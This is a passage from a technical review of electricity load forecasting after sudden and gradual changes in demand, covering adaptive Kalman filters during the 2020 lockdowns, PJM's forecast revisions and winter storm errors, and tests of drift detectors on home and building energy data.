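The list f(t) holds the day's value of each term, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up. The variance of ε is σ². The matrix Q, the covariance of η, sets how far the multipliers can wander from one day to the next. When the actual load arrives, the filter calculates

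K(t) = P(t) f(t) / (f(t)·P(t) f(t) + σ²)

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + K(t) × (y(t) − θ̂(t)·f(t))

P(t+1) = P(t) − K(t) f(t)ᵀ P(t) + Q

P is the uncertainty about the multipliers, and the gain K is the share of today's error that goes into each of them. The arithmetic is the same as in Harrison and West's repair from the 1980s, where more uncertainty gives new errors more weight, but here it runs every day without an alarm.

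A model with only one multiplier, for the overall level of load, shows how quickly forecasts adapt. With σ² = 1 and Q = 0.01, the gain settles at about 9.5%. If load then suddenly drops by 5,000 MW and stays at the lower level, the forecast is still about 3,700 MW too high on the fourth day. If the forecaster knows the date of the drop and sets Q to 1 for that day alone, the gain jumps to 52% and then declines, and the error on the fourth day is about 1,150 MW.

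Obst and colleagues did the same with their ten multipliers. They first chose the Q that made the pre-lockdown data most probable, so it reflected the slow drift of ordinary years. Then they raised it for a single day, March 16, 2020. The official lockdown began at noon on March 17, but they judged that behavior had already changed. They set the date by hand because, they explain, any method that sets Q from the data necessarily lags.

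### The French results

The table gives the MAPE in percent for three periods. A dash means the method did not yet exist as a separate forecast, because it needs the break.

| Method | Given the date? | Sept. 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GAM | No | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM refitted daily, recent days weighted more | No | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
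| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | No | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 except at the break | Yes | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Adaptive Kalman filter | No | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Adaptive Kalman filter with the break | Yes | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned GAM | Yes | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Italian correction | Yes | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Italian correction, then fine-tuned | Yes | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | No | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
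| Weighted average of all forecasts | Yes | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Daily adaptation alone cut the error in the first month from 4.83% to 3.66%. Giving the filter the date of the change as well cut it to 2.73%. The difference of 0.93 percentage points estimates how much a correct alarm reduces the error of a model that already adapts. From mid-April the difference was only 0.27 points, because the filter without the date had adapted by then.

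The estimate depends on how fast the model adapts on its own. With Q at zero, the filter treats the multipliers as constant and weights a day in 2012 and yesterday equally, so it did no better than the frozen GAM in the first month. Giving that filter the date reduced its error by 2.02 points. Every method with an error below 3% in the first month was given the date.

A real detector would have gained less than 0.93 points, since it would have raised its alarm some days late and might also have raised false alarms. In the one-multiplier example, a false alarm does little harm, because the reset makes the typical error about 9% larger the next day and the effect then fades. It would do more harm in the real model, where resetting all ten multipliers makes the next forecast follow roughly 90% of a single day's error.

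The test was also easier than forecasting in a control room. Obst and colleagues used the temperatures that actually occurred, partly so that others could reproduce the results with open data. The figures in the table therefore don't include weather forecast error. Their model for 18:00 uses the load at 18:00 the day before, which a forecaster with an early afternoon deadline doesn't yet have. They also chose their methods after the lockdown had begun, when its general effect on load was clear.

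### Fine-tuning and the Italian correction

Fine-tuning adjusts all the coefficients, so it can change the shape of a curve, which multipliers cannot do. It starts from the old coefficients and takes a limited number of small steps (50 to 100 in the French study) in the direction that most reduces the error on the new data. Stopping early keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones, so a few days of lockdown cannot erase what the model learned from eight years of data. The results were close to those of the Kalman filter with the break, at 2.78% in the first month.

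Neither method could help on the first day, when there was no French lockdown data to learn from. Italian lockdown data was available because Italy had locked down on March 9, by the paper's dating, a week before the French break. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar GAM to Italian load from 2015 to 2019, fine-tuned it on Italian data from February 28 onward, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian load and added them to the French coefficients, leaving out the curve for the time of year, which differs too much between countries.

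On March 16 and 17 the corrected model had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, against 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with the break and 3,005 MW for the frozen GAM. The correction, which was based on Italian data, worked best in the first few days. It then became less accurate because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month of lockdown. From mid-April the corrected model's MAPE was 6.09%, almost twice that of the frozen GAM. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data as it came in reduced its MAPE to 1.72%.

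The correction worked because places that locked down earlier showed roughly how load would change elsewhere, which is also why American operators watched Italy in March. Experience borrowed this way is a good first guess, but someone has to withdraw it once local data arrive.

### Weighting many forecasts

Expert aggregation automatically withdraws poor forecasts. The final forecast is a weighted average of individual forecasts, called "experts". In the simplest version, an expert's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total past loss). Loss is a measure of error, and the learning rate η sets how quickly the weights react. Obst and colleagues used ML-Poly, a refinement that sets its own learning rates and gives more weight to an expert that would have improved the average than to one that is merely accurate.

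The difference matters when experts err in opposite directions. If one forecast is 4,000 MW too high and another is 3,000 MW too low, weights of 3/7 and 4/7 cancel the errors. The rule that treats every day as a Saturday had the largest error of any expert in the first month, 6.09%, but its forecasts were too low while the others were too high. Including it cut the error of the average from 3.01% to 2.54%. It and the Italian correction immediately received large weights, which shrank as the Kalman and fine-tuned models received more data. After mid-April, including the Saturday rule raised the average's error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

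Even the average had nearly twice its normal error during the first month.

### The 2021 competition

The French researchers soon had a chance to test these methods on load that had not yet occurred. The engineering association IEEE ran a contest on its DataPort site, which drew 239 registrations, to forecast the load of an unnamed city, where demand averaged 1.1 gigawatts. Each day for 30 days, teams received data up to 8 a.m., including the recent load that earlier competitions had withheld, and forecast the load for every hour of the next day.

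*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, by Farrokhabadi and colleagues, lists the winners' mean absolute error on the final leaderboard as 10.8 MW, about 1% of the city's average load. The persistence benchmark's error was 15.5 MW. Of the 20 finishers, ten did worse than the benchmark, one beat it by less than 1%, and only nine beat it by a statistically significant margin.

Poor weather data probably made the benchmark look stronger. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) found that the temperature forecasts the organizers supplied had an average error of 3.0 °C in 2020. Using the temperature from one or two days earlier as the forecast gave an average error of 2.1 °C. They corrected the supplied forecasts using recent errors, which reduced the average error to 1.7 °C.

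De Vilmarest and Goude won by applying the Kalman filter to several types of model. In a small neural network, they froze every layer except the last, whose weights act like the multipliers on a GAM's curves. They also corrected each forecast for errors in the latest 24 hours of data, and combined the results with ML-Poly. The table gives the mean absolute error in MW over the 30 test days, with the 24-hour correction included.

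| Adaptation | Autoregressive | Linear | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None since January 1, 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman, Q = 0 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Kalman, Q = 0 except on March 1, 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Kalman, Q tuned on data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, with a break on March 1, 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
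| Kalman, larger Q based on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| VIKING, which estimates Q as it goes | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The frozen linear model and the frozen GAM were both less accurate than the persistence benchmark. The weighted average of all 28 combinations had an error of 10.9 MW, only slightly lower than the best single model's 11.2 MW.

A model's speed of adaptation can also go out of date. Q sets that speed, and a value tuned on the quiet years before 2020 was too small for 2020. A larger value cut the linear model's error by a quarter, though De Vilmarest and Goude note that it was not the best choice on earlier data.

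Resetting on the break date was very valuable in the French study, but here it harmed three of the four models with Q at zero. A likely reason is that the reset discarded what these filters had learned before March 2020, so they entered January 2021 with no information from an ordinary January. Even a correct alarm in March can leave a model worse off the following winter if the repair discards too much.

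The winners' interventions did not help either. During the month they swapped experts in and out, averaged in a forecast close to the benchmark for two days, and on February 8 relied on a single model because it had done well the week before. Keeping their first day's strategy throughout would have given an error of 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. Dispatchers had improved forecasts by hand in March 2020, but they knew from the news what was happening, whereas the contestants were mostly reacting to a few days of scores.

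Hongqiao Peng of Guangdong Power Grid came second and was the only one of the top four not to combine forecasts from several models. Like every other team that Farrokhabadi and colleagues reviewed, Peng used data from recent days to retrain or update. Ziel, who came third, fitted each model to windows of eight lengths, from 28 days to about three years (*Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, 2022). Short windows let a model adjust to new habits, while long ones include several winters. For February 1, the method combined five models: two regressions on about three years of data, one on about three months, a GAM on seven months and a simple smoothing model. Ziel's error was 23.4% below the benchmark's.

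None of this tested detection. The 30 test days ran from January 18 to February 16, 2021, so every team could train on the ten months of data since the shock. Ziel chose to begin evaluating models on June 1, 2020, because the effects of the hard shutdown seemed to have vanished by then. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the submitted methods would withstand another sudden change.

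### Outside signals

De Vilmarest and Goude wanted to make Q depend on an index of lockdown strictness, but the rules banned outside data and hid the city's location. Other researchers had tried such signals, mostly records of where people go.

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, forecast load for 12 regions of the United States and Europe from May 1 to 15, 2020, with and without mobility data that Google and Apple collect from phones. A neural network trained on 2018 and 2019 data had an average MAPE of 11.4% across the regions. Retraining it on data from February 15 to April 30, 2020 made its forecasts worse in seven regions and left the average at 11.3%. Adding mobility data to the retrained model cut the average to 5.4%. Training the networks of several regions together, so that they shared their first layers,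 cut it to 3.1%.

Those are large gains, but the frozen network was a weak baseline. For France, it had an error of 22.7%, and the best mobility model had 4.1%. The frozen GAM of Obst and colleagues, which used no mobility data, had an error of 3.12% over a longer period that includes the same two weeks. The GAM used actual temperatures, but that probably explains little of the gap between 22.7% and 3.12%. Much of the gain from mobility data in this test may have come from correcting a fault in the network.

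Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, found a smaller effect for New York State. They tested three types of neural network on the ten weeks after the stay-at-home order of March 22, 2020, using mobility as an alternative to weather data. They describe a slight improvement, but they measured it against the worst of the three unadjusted networks, which had an error of 5.32%. The other two had errors of 4.48% and 4.85% without adjustment, and 4.84% and 5.26% with mobility data. Using counts of COVID cases gave still larger errors. Training only on weekends from before the order helped most, cutting the errors to between 3.85% and 4.13%.

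In France, road traffic data improved a continually updated GAM by 1% during the lockdown, according to July 2021 slides by Obst and colleagues, who do not say whether they mean one percentage point. After the lockdown the effect was inconsistent. Traffic is only a stand-in for the number of people in offices and shops, and the two can diverge once some people drive to work again and others don't.

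### Online learning in Melbourne

Melbourne had two long lockdowns in 2020 with a reopening between them, which makes it a better test of repeated change. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, studied 13 groups of buildings near the city center. They trained each model on the first three months of data, then either froze it or updated it after every hourly reading, which is called online learning. Online learning can cause a network to lose old patterns as it learns new ones, so they also tried FSNet, a network designed to keep both.

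The paper gives full results for one group of buildings, whose load averaged 160 kWh an hour. A standard network (LSTM) had a mean absolute error of 18 kWh before the first lockdown. Without updates, its error during that lockdown was 180 kWh, more than the average load and three times the error of copying the same hour from the previous week. With hourly updates, its error was 21 kWh, while FSNet's was 14 kWh with the same inputs. FSNet was the best method for 12 of the 13 groups, and its error averaged 35% below the runner-up's.

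Prabowo and colleagues also found that, once the models could update, electricity use was easier to forecast during lockdowns than in normal times. For nine of the 13 groups, the hardest period to forecast was before the first lockdown. This is partly because empty buildings use electricity more steadily, and partly because they measured errors in kWh, so errors tended to be smaller when load was lower.

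Pedestrian counts from street sensors improved the best model for five of the 13 groups, by 3% to 23% in nearly every period. They did not help the other eight, and in the group described above, adding both pedestrian counts and temperature gave a worse result than adding either alone. Two features of the test make all the updated models look better than they would in practice. The models received hourly readings immediately, which would not happen in day-ahead forecasting, and the researchers limited forecasts to the range of loads within each period, which could not be known in advance.

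### What adaptation can hide

An adaptive model leaves less error for a monitor to detect, as exponential smoothing did for the tracking signals of the 1960s. In the one-multiplier example, a lasting shift of one standard deviation raises a CUSUM with the usual settings to about 1.8 in a week, ignoring random scatter. The CUSUM then falls back without reaching its threshold of 5. With a frozen model, the same shift triggers an alarm after about ten days.

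Even when the forecasts stay accurate, an unnoticed change in demand matters to planners, who have to decide whether the lost demand will return, and to anyone running a second model that does not adapt. The simplest safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the model running beside the adaptive one, as grid operators did with their backcasts in 2020, and to monitor the difference between the two forecasts.

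The adaptive model's parameters are also worth watching. When Obst and colleagues fine-tuned their GAM on the lockdown, the coefficients that link each day's load to the previous day's were among the few that changed much. Monday's fell sharply and Saturday's rose, because the usual rise in load from Sunday to Monday and the usual drop from Friday to Saturday had both shrunk. An engineer could have inferred from these changes alone that offices had closed. The multipliers are harder to interpret. The July 2021 slides warn that, over short periods, the data may not be enough to separate the effects in an adaptive GAM. In a warm April, for instance, falling load could appear as a smaller multiplier on temperature or as a lower constant, with nearly the same forecasts.

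The other danger is that the model learns from something temporary. Wang and Wang added each new week of New York data to the training set before forecasting the next. The method worked about as well as the weekend-only models until the sixth week after the order, which was unusual in some way they could not explain. Once that week was in the training set, errors in the seventh rose sharply, whichever extra inputs the networks had. Ziel raises a similar problem that appears a year later, because lockdowns disrupted the yearly pattern in load. A model that forecasts spring 2021 using load from twelve months earlier is relying on data from spring 2020.

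De Vilmarest and Goude noticed that their models had forecast too much load on February 5 in each of the three previous years, perhaps because of a local holiday, and lowered their forecast for that day by up to about 4%. A week later they adjusted the recorded load for February 5 so that it would not distort the next Friday's forecast, which used the previous week's load as an input. They could make these corrections only because the same date had been unusual three times before. When an unusual day is the first of its kind, forecasters cannot tell from the load whether their models should learn from it or leave it out.

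## Slow changes and rare extremes in demand, 2008 to 2026

Unlike the lockdowns, most changes in electricity demand have no clear start date. Households buy more efficient air conditioners, install rooftop solar panels or turn down the heating, and no single day's load looks wrong. Extreme weather, by contrast, causes large forecast errors that disappear after a few days, even if nobody changes the model. PJM has faced both problems since 2008, and its reports and committee papers give figures for much of what happened.

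### PJM's peak forecasts after the recession

As the American Public Power Association explains, PJM's daily forecast is separate from the long-term forecast it publishes each year for planning. PJM uses the long-term forecast to decide which power lines to build and how much generating capacity to buy in auctions about three years ahead. Its staff issued their first independent long-term forecast in 2006, using a regression of daily peak load on the weather, the calendar and local economic activity. PJM bought the economic forecasts from an outside firm.

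The model responded to the recession at first. PJM (2009) forecast a summer peak of 134,428 MW for 2009, 1.4% below the weather-adjusted peak of 2008. But according to PJM's *Load Forecasting Model Whitepaper* (2016), the economic forecasts kept predicting robust growth while the economy recovered slowly. Each year's load forecast for a given future summer tended to be lower than the previous year's.

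The faulty economic forecast therefore accounted for most of the error in the early years. PJM checked this by rerunning its old models with more recent economic figures, much as a backcast replaces forecast temperatures with actual ones. The remaining error came from the load model and grew with each new forecast. Analysis in 2014 traced it to a breakdown in the relationship between load and the economy, partly because equipment was becoming more efficient. The bad economic forecast had helped to hide this concept drift.

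By the end of 2012, people inside and outside PJM were calling for the forecasting model to be fixed. In 2013 the staff tested about ten changes and adopted none. Replacing the index of economic activity with its six components made the model fit past load better in every zone, but its forecasts became very unstable. Discarding the oldest data, two years at a time, brought no significant improvement until the staff had removed at least eight years, and by then some zones' forecasts were much higher than before and others much lower.

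The January 2015 forecast included what PJM (2015) called a short-term solution, a variable that marked 2013 and 2014 as different and generally lowered the results. The full repair came in the 2016 report, about eight years after the recession began and three years after the calls for action. The new model included indexes of how many homes and businesses owned each type of equipment and how efficient that equipment was. Its forecasts of summer peaks three years ahead were 4.1% lower than the old practices would have produced. The equipment indexes lowered them by 3.4 points, changes to the treatment of weather and recent errors by 1.4, and rooftop solar by 0.4, while a shorter weather history raised them by 1.1.

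An earlier alarm might not have led PJM to fix its model sooner. When PJM (2015) tested the new model that October, it noted that the equipment trends had only recently become valuable for forecasting.

The date when the forecasts became good again is harder to establish. In January 2020 PIEOUG (2020), a user group of public-interest and environmental organizations, complained that the forecast behind PJM's main capacity auction "has been high every time". But an auction in 2016 bought capacity for the summer of 2019, so by January 2020 there had been at most one summer in which to test the new model's auction forecasts. Utility Dive reported that PJM's planning director, Tom Falin, acknowledged "a history of over-forecasting".

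The errors led PJM to postpone or cancel transmission projects it had already approved and to buy more capacity than it needed. Two environmental groups estimated that as much as 18.7 GW of excess supply had cleared one auction. PIEOUG blamed both the load forecast and the price assumptions PJM used in its auctions.

### Waiting years for an outcome

A forecast made in 2006 for 2009 cannot be checked until 2009. When the calls for a repair grew at the end of 2012, PJM had only four summers against which to check its three-year-ahead forecasts. It scored its models on the ten highest-load days of each year, which gave 40 data points, but the ten days in one summer share the same economy and the same stock of air conditioners, so for detecting drift they count as little more than one data point.

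With the usual settings, a CUSUM takes about ten readings to detect a steady bias of one standard deviation. That is ten days for a day-ahead forecast, but for a three-year-ahead forecast with one reading a year it is ten years, plus the three years before the first reading arrives. A bias of 2.5 standard deviations takes about three readings to detect, so someone who objected after four summers did so about as early as is statistically possible.

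Forecast revisions offer a faster check because they can be counted before actual demand is known. Every year PJM issues a new forecast for the same future summer. If the forecasts make good use of what is known, each revision is about as likely to go up as down, so five downward revisions in a row would happen by chance only one time in 32. This check still gives only one reading a year, because a single new assumption about the economy shifts the forecasts for every future summer at once.

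Checking the first year of each forecast also saves time, but the signal is weaker. If a model overstates growth by half a percentage point a year, its forecast is 0.5% too high after one year and 1.5% after three.

### Data centers

Since 2023 PJM has mostly revised its forecasts upward. The table gives the growth in summer peak load that PJM forecast each year for roughly the following ten years. The first two figures come from Energy Central and the last two from Utility Dive.

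| Forecast of | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2024 | 1.7% | 18% |
| 2025 | 3.1% | 36% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 42% |

In 2024 PJM attributed the increase to electric vehicles, industry and consumer demand for technology. According to the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, the largest influence more recently has been the new demand that utilities expect in the near term, mostly from data centers. A regression on past load can't predict demand from unbuilt data centers, so PJM depends on lists of planned projects. In 2025 it began seeking some minimum commitment from a project before including it in the forecast for the next three years.

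The resulting forecast fell in the near term and rose in the long term. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026) reports cuts to the summer peak of 2,564 MW for 2026 (1.6%) and 4,414 MW for 2028. PJM attributed the 2026 cut mainly to stricter vetting of large projects and a weaker economic outlook. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reported that PJM's latest auction, for 2027 to 2028, cost $16.4 billion and still fell about 6 GW short of the required reserves. PJM's lower forecast for the summer of 2027 reduced that shortfall to about 2.6 GW.

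Repeated upward revisions don't show whether the earlier or the later forecasts are wrong. The forecasts of 2023 may have missed real growth, or those of 2025 and 2026 may include projects that will never open. The cut for 2028 suggests that the later forecasts did include some such projects. Metered demand in the summer of 2028, two years after the auction, will show which forecasts for that year were closer.

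The same growth barely affects the daily forecast. PJM's explanation of a high forecast in January 2026 included about 2 GW of load growth since January 2025. That is 5 or 6 MW a day, while an ordinary error at the daily peak is close to 2,000 MW. A model that uses last week's load as an input follows the growth without anyone noticing.

### Rooftop solar

Rooftop solar panels lower metered load, and in California in the spring of 2020 this effect was hard to separate from that of the lockdown. Invenia compared each hour of April 2020 with the same hour a year earlier, adjusted for temperature, and found lower demand between 10 a.m. and 7 p.m. It thought new rooftop panels probably explained a large part of the drop.

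The baseline determines how much of the effect of new solar panels is wrongly attributed to the lockdown. A comparison with the previous year wrongly includes the effect of twelve months of new panels. Itron's baseline, the average of the three previous years, was on average two years out of date. With a backcast from a model with data up to February 2020, the error would be limited to panels installed in the last few weeks.

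Weather and time of day also help to distinguish solar panels from empty offices as the cause of lower load. Panels produce nothing before sunrise and little under thick cloud, whereas an empty office uses less electricity even on dull mornings. If load at 13:00 is far below the old model's estimate on sunny days but close to it on cloudy ones, panels are the more likely cause.

PJM first adjusted its long-term forecast to account for rooftop solar in 2016. PJM estimates how much power the panels produced in each past hour from their capacity and the cloud cover, and adds this to the metered load. It then fits the model to the total and subtracts the expected solar output from the forecast. In the 2016 report, panels with a capacity of 2,555 MW lowered the summer peak by 574 MW. They had no effect on the winter peak, which typically came at 7 p.m., after dark. PJM expected the reduction in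 the summer peak to reach 2,441 MW by 2031.

### Why an average error misses a slow change

Routine retraining absorbs much of a slow change. Suppose load falls by 1% a year and engineers refit a model with no trend term every month to the latest twelve months of data. The data are six months old on average, so the forecast runs about 0.5% too high. The error stays at about that size for as long as the decline lasts, even after demand has fallen by 5%.

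A bias of this size hardly changes the usual error measures. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 2%, the MAPE is about 1.6%, and a steady bias of 1% raises it only to about 1.8%. PJM's average error at the daily peak varies by more than that from month to month without any drift. It was 1.17% in November 2025, according to RTO Insider, and 1.57% in December. A CUSUM of the signed errors would detect the bias, but only after about five weeks.

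Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If new solar panels lower load by 2,000 MW at 13:00 and electric cars add 2,000 MW at 20:00, the day's average signed error does not change. PJM's old long-term model had a seasonal version of this problem. Changes in how it treated weather and recent errors lowered the summer peak forecast by 1.4% and raised the winter one by 1.4%, so averaging the two seasons would have hidden the need for those changes.

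### French energy savings in 2022 and 2023

During the energy crisis that followed 2021, the European Union set its members a binding target to cut electricity demand by 5% in peak hours, and French demand fell in the winter of 2022 to 2023. *Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025), a thesis on forecasting methods, describes the background. Offices and borders stayed open, so forecasters knew that a campaign to save energy was under way but not how many people would follow it.

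An adaptive model can follow such a change with little visible error. Suppose savings grow by 0.1% of load a day for 50 days, reaching 5%. A Kalman filter with a gain of 9.5%, as in the one-multiplier example from the lockdown, would forecast about 1% too high while the savings were growing, then recover within a few weeks. French models had a typical error of about 1.3% before the pandemic, so this bias would be easy to overlook. A frozen model would forecast 5% too high by day 50.

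Doumèche, Goude and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, added data on where people were to such models. The phone company Orange, which has 30 to 40% of the French market, measured traffic on its network and adjusted the figures to represent the population. Unlike data from phone apps, these figures are not limited to users who agree to share their location. Adding them reduced forecast errors by roughly 10% compared with the best existing methods.

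A tenth of a 1.3% error is only 0.13 percentage points. That is far less than the gains in some of the lockdown studies, but those started from much weaker models. The index of people at work helped by accounting for drops in demand during holidays. Indexes of residents and tourists had no significant effect on national demand. None of these data show whether someone has turned down a thermostat, but they can help isolate energy savings by explaining the part of a drop in load that comes from people being away.

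### Two winter storms

FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that PJM's daily peak forecast exceeded its 3% error target on only one day between December 1 and 23. That day must have been December 23, when the storm arrived. PJM's forecast peak of 126,968 MW was 6.6% below the actual peak of 136,010 MW. The forecast for December 24 was 7.2% too low. A check of the model on December 22 would have given no reason for an alarm.

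The overnight forecast was also far off. PJM (2023) reported in its first account of the storm that the lowest load on Christmas Eve was about 40,000 MW above the next-highest low for that date in ten years. Early on December 23, as the cold was moving in, PJM forecast 119,745 MW for 08:00 the next day. The economist Paul Sotkiewicz puts the error in that forecast at 8.6%.

In its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), PJM, like FERC's staff, blamed a lack of comparable history. It had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the temperature fell faster than on any day in at least ten years. In earlier years PJM had tended to forecast too much load over the holidays, so its staff had adjusted their methods to compensate, which probably made the forecast for December 23 worse.

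In January 2026 PJM instead forecast too much load. On January 22 it forecast 147,347 MW for 08:00 on Tuesday, January 27, which would have been a winter record. Actual load stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the storm. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) shows that the effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was 6°F higher than forecast that day. The same slides attribute about 2 GW of the forecast to temperatures 2°F colder than on the day of the previous record, or about 1 GW per degree. At that rate, the temperature error explains about 6 GW of the miss, which was more than 7 GW. Closed schools and offices may explain some of the rest.

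PJM could not wait for a better forecast because many gas plants needed a commitment for the whole weekend and Monday. It had to choose them by 09:00 on Friday, January 23, almost four days before the expected peak. Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*, for PJM's independent market monitor, put uplift payments at $805 million over ten days. Uplift covers plant costs that market prices do not. High gas prices and doubts about fuel supplies also raised these payments, so the share due to forecast error is unknown.

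The day-ahead errors at the peak were 7.65% on January 27 and 5.41% on January 28. They are barely visible in PJM's monthly averages, which Marcus Smith and David Kimmel presented to its Operating Committee in early 2026.

| Month | Average error, all hours | Average error, daily peak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.78% | 1.57% |
| January 2026 | 1.73% | 1.87% |
| February 2026 | 1.76% | 1.71% |

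Across all hours, January had the most accurate forecasts of the three months. The two storm days raised the month's average peak error from about 1.55% to 1.87%, still well within the 3% target.

### What a model learns from one storm

Retraining a model immediately after a miss of 9,000 MW can distort its forecasts for milder days. Suppose a model fits a straight line to load and temperature on 60 winter days, with an average temperature of 30°F and a standard deviation of 6°F. The next day is 5°F, and load is 9,000 MW above the line. Refitting the model to all 61 days raises its forecast for another 5°F day by about 2,100 MW. It also makes the line steeper, which raises the forecast for a 20°F day by about 900 MW and lowers the forecast for a 40°F day by about 700 MW.

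If the extra 9,000 MW was the normal response to severe cold, the refit slightly improves the forecast for the next very cold day but worsens it for ordinary days, because the true response is curved. If the extra load came from something specific to that day, such as families being at home before Christmas, the refit worsens the forecasts for both kinds of day. More flexible models can react even more strongly to a single day. For example, a decision tree that puts the new day in a group of its own will forecast that day's load for every later day below, say, 10°F.

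A single storm can be a misleading example. Averaged over PJM's region, the coldest air temperature was 4°F during Elliott and 6°F during the January 2026 storm, but the load forecast was far too low for Elliott and far too high for the 2026 storm. Much of the 2026 error came from the weather forecast, so a load model should be trained on that week only with the actual temperatures as inputs.

Models need examples of severe cold, so leaving extremes out does not solve the problem either. A short history helps a model keep up with changing habits but contains few such examples. PJM's three years up to mid-2022 included only three winters, and the pandemic had disturbed part of that period. RTO Insider reported that PJM was trying to keep pandemic data out of its near-term algorithm, which would shorten the usable record further. Even ordinary winters pose a milder version of this problem.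 After a cold spell in December 2025, PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) listed modeling the season's first cold weather as a challenge.

### Telling a storm from a lasting change

A drift detector cannot distinguish a rare extreme from a lasting change in demand on the day of the alarm. With a standard deviation of 2% and the usual settings, a CUSUM of PJM's peak errors would have raised an alarm on December 24, 2022, the second day of Winter Storm Elliott, and on January 28, 2026, again after two days of large errors. A lockdown that caused errors of the same size would have triggered an alarm just as quickly.

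A forecaster can find out whether demand has really changed by waiting, since errors from a storm end with the storm. But the January cold lasted more than a week, and waiting for normal weather would have meant no answer until February. If demand had changed, the forecasts would have been bad every day until then. Finding the cause is faster. A backcast can show within a day that the temperature forecast was at fault, and the forecaster can tell from news of a storm or a lockdown whether to expect the old pattern to return.

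Forecasters sometimes don't find the cause of an error. PJM's forecast went badly wrong during a hot spell in early October 2019, and in mid-November its staff still had questions about why.

In other cases, forecasters learn the cause too late to use it in the day-ahead forecast. PJM must publish that forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and the winter peak comes between 7 and 9 a.m. The announcements have no common format, each depends on local judgment, and nobody has a reliable way to convert them into megawatts. PJM says that remote work has made closures more common, so a disturbance that once lasted a day or two may now be part of a slow change in demand.

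## Drift detectors tested on load data, 2021 to 2026

An engineer who suspects a model will go out of date can leave it alone, retrain it on a fixed schedule, retrain it when a drift detector raises an alarm, or adjust it slightly with each new batch of readings. The lockdown studies mostly compared frozen models with continuously updated ones. Since 2021, several groups have also tested detectors such as ADWIN and DDM on energy data, so we can estimate how much the alarms help. Nearly all of these groups used data from single homes and buildings, whose load is more erratic than a whole grid's.

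### Alarms against daily updates

Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023), in *DA-LSTM*, forecast the electricity use of nine Swedish homes one hour ahead. Their model is an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one reading to the next. They trained it on about ten months of data from each home and tested it on the following two months. Any changes in these data are real, but nobody recorded when they happened.

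Their detector ignores forecast errors. Each day it compares the distribution of the day's load, q, with the distribution for all earlier days, p, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a home normally uses more than 1 kW in 20% of readings, and today it did so in 60%. If readings are sorted only by whether they exceed 1 kW, D is 0.12. Bayram and colleagues use the square root of D, which is 0.35 in this case.

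The detector then ranks the new value among the home's earlier ones and raises an alarm if it falls in the most extreme 7%, 10% or 15%, depending on the setting. Bayram and colleagues say this removes the need for a fixed threshold, which helps because a change that is large for a quiet home may be ordinary for an erratic one. But someone still has to choose the percentage, which roughly sets how often the alarm should go off when nothing has changed. At 7%, a home with stable habits should produce about four alarms in two months. In the test, one house produced 20 alarms and three apartments produced none.

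After each alarm, the network updated its weights on the new data alone. Averaged over the nine homes, the MAPE was 8.00% with no updates, 7.36% at the 7% setting and 6.04% at the 15% setting. Updating the network every day, with no detector, gave an average MAPE of 4.39% and the lowest error in eight of the nine homes.

The alarms did save money on cloud computing, which cost €212 for all nine homes over the test period with daily updates and €76 with the 15% alarm setting. When Bayram and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy by the cost, one of the alarm settings had the best ratio in seven homes. That ratio leaves out what forecast errors cost the user. Daily updating cost about 40 cents per home per day, which is a serious expense for a utility that forecasts a million meters separately but trivial for a grid operator with a few dozen models.

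In *Data-Driven Machine Learning Models for Complex Building Energy Load Predictions*, Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison at two sites where they knew more about what had changed. One was a German daycare center that closed in March 2020, and the other was a district heating network in Munich, where heat demand grew as new buildings joined. At each site they trained a random forest on one year of data and used it to forecast load one hour ahead throughout the next year.

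Retraining every day reduced the mean absolute error by 26% at the daycare center and 42% on the heating network. Retraining only when ADWIN raised an alarm reduced it by 9% and 27%, using 27 and 34 models in the year instead of 365. DDM used even fewer models. It improved the heating network forecasts but made the daycare forecasts slightly worse than never retraining.

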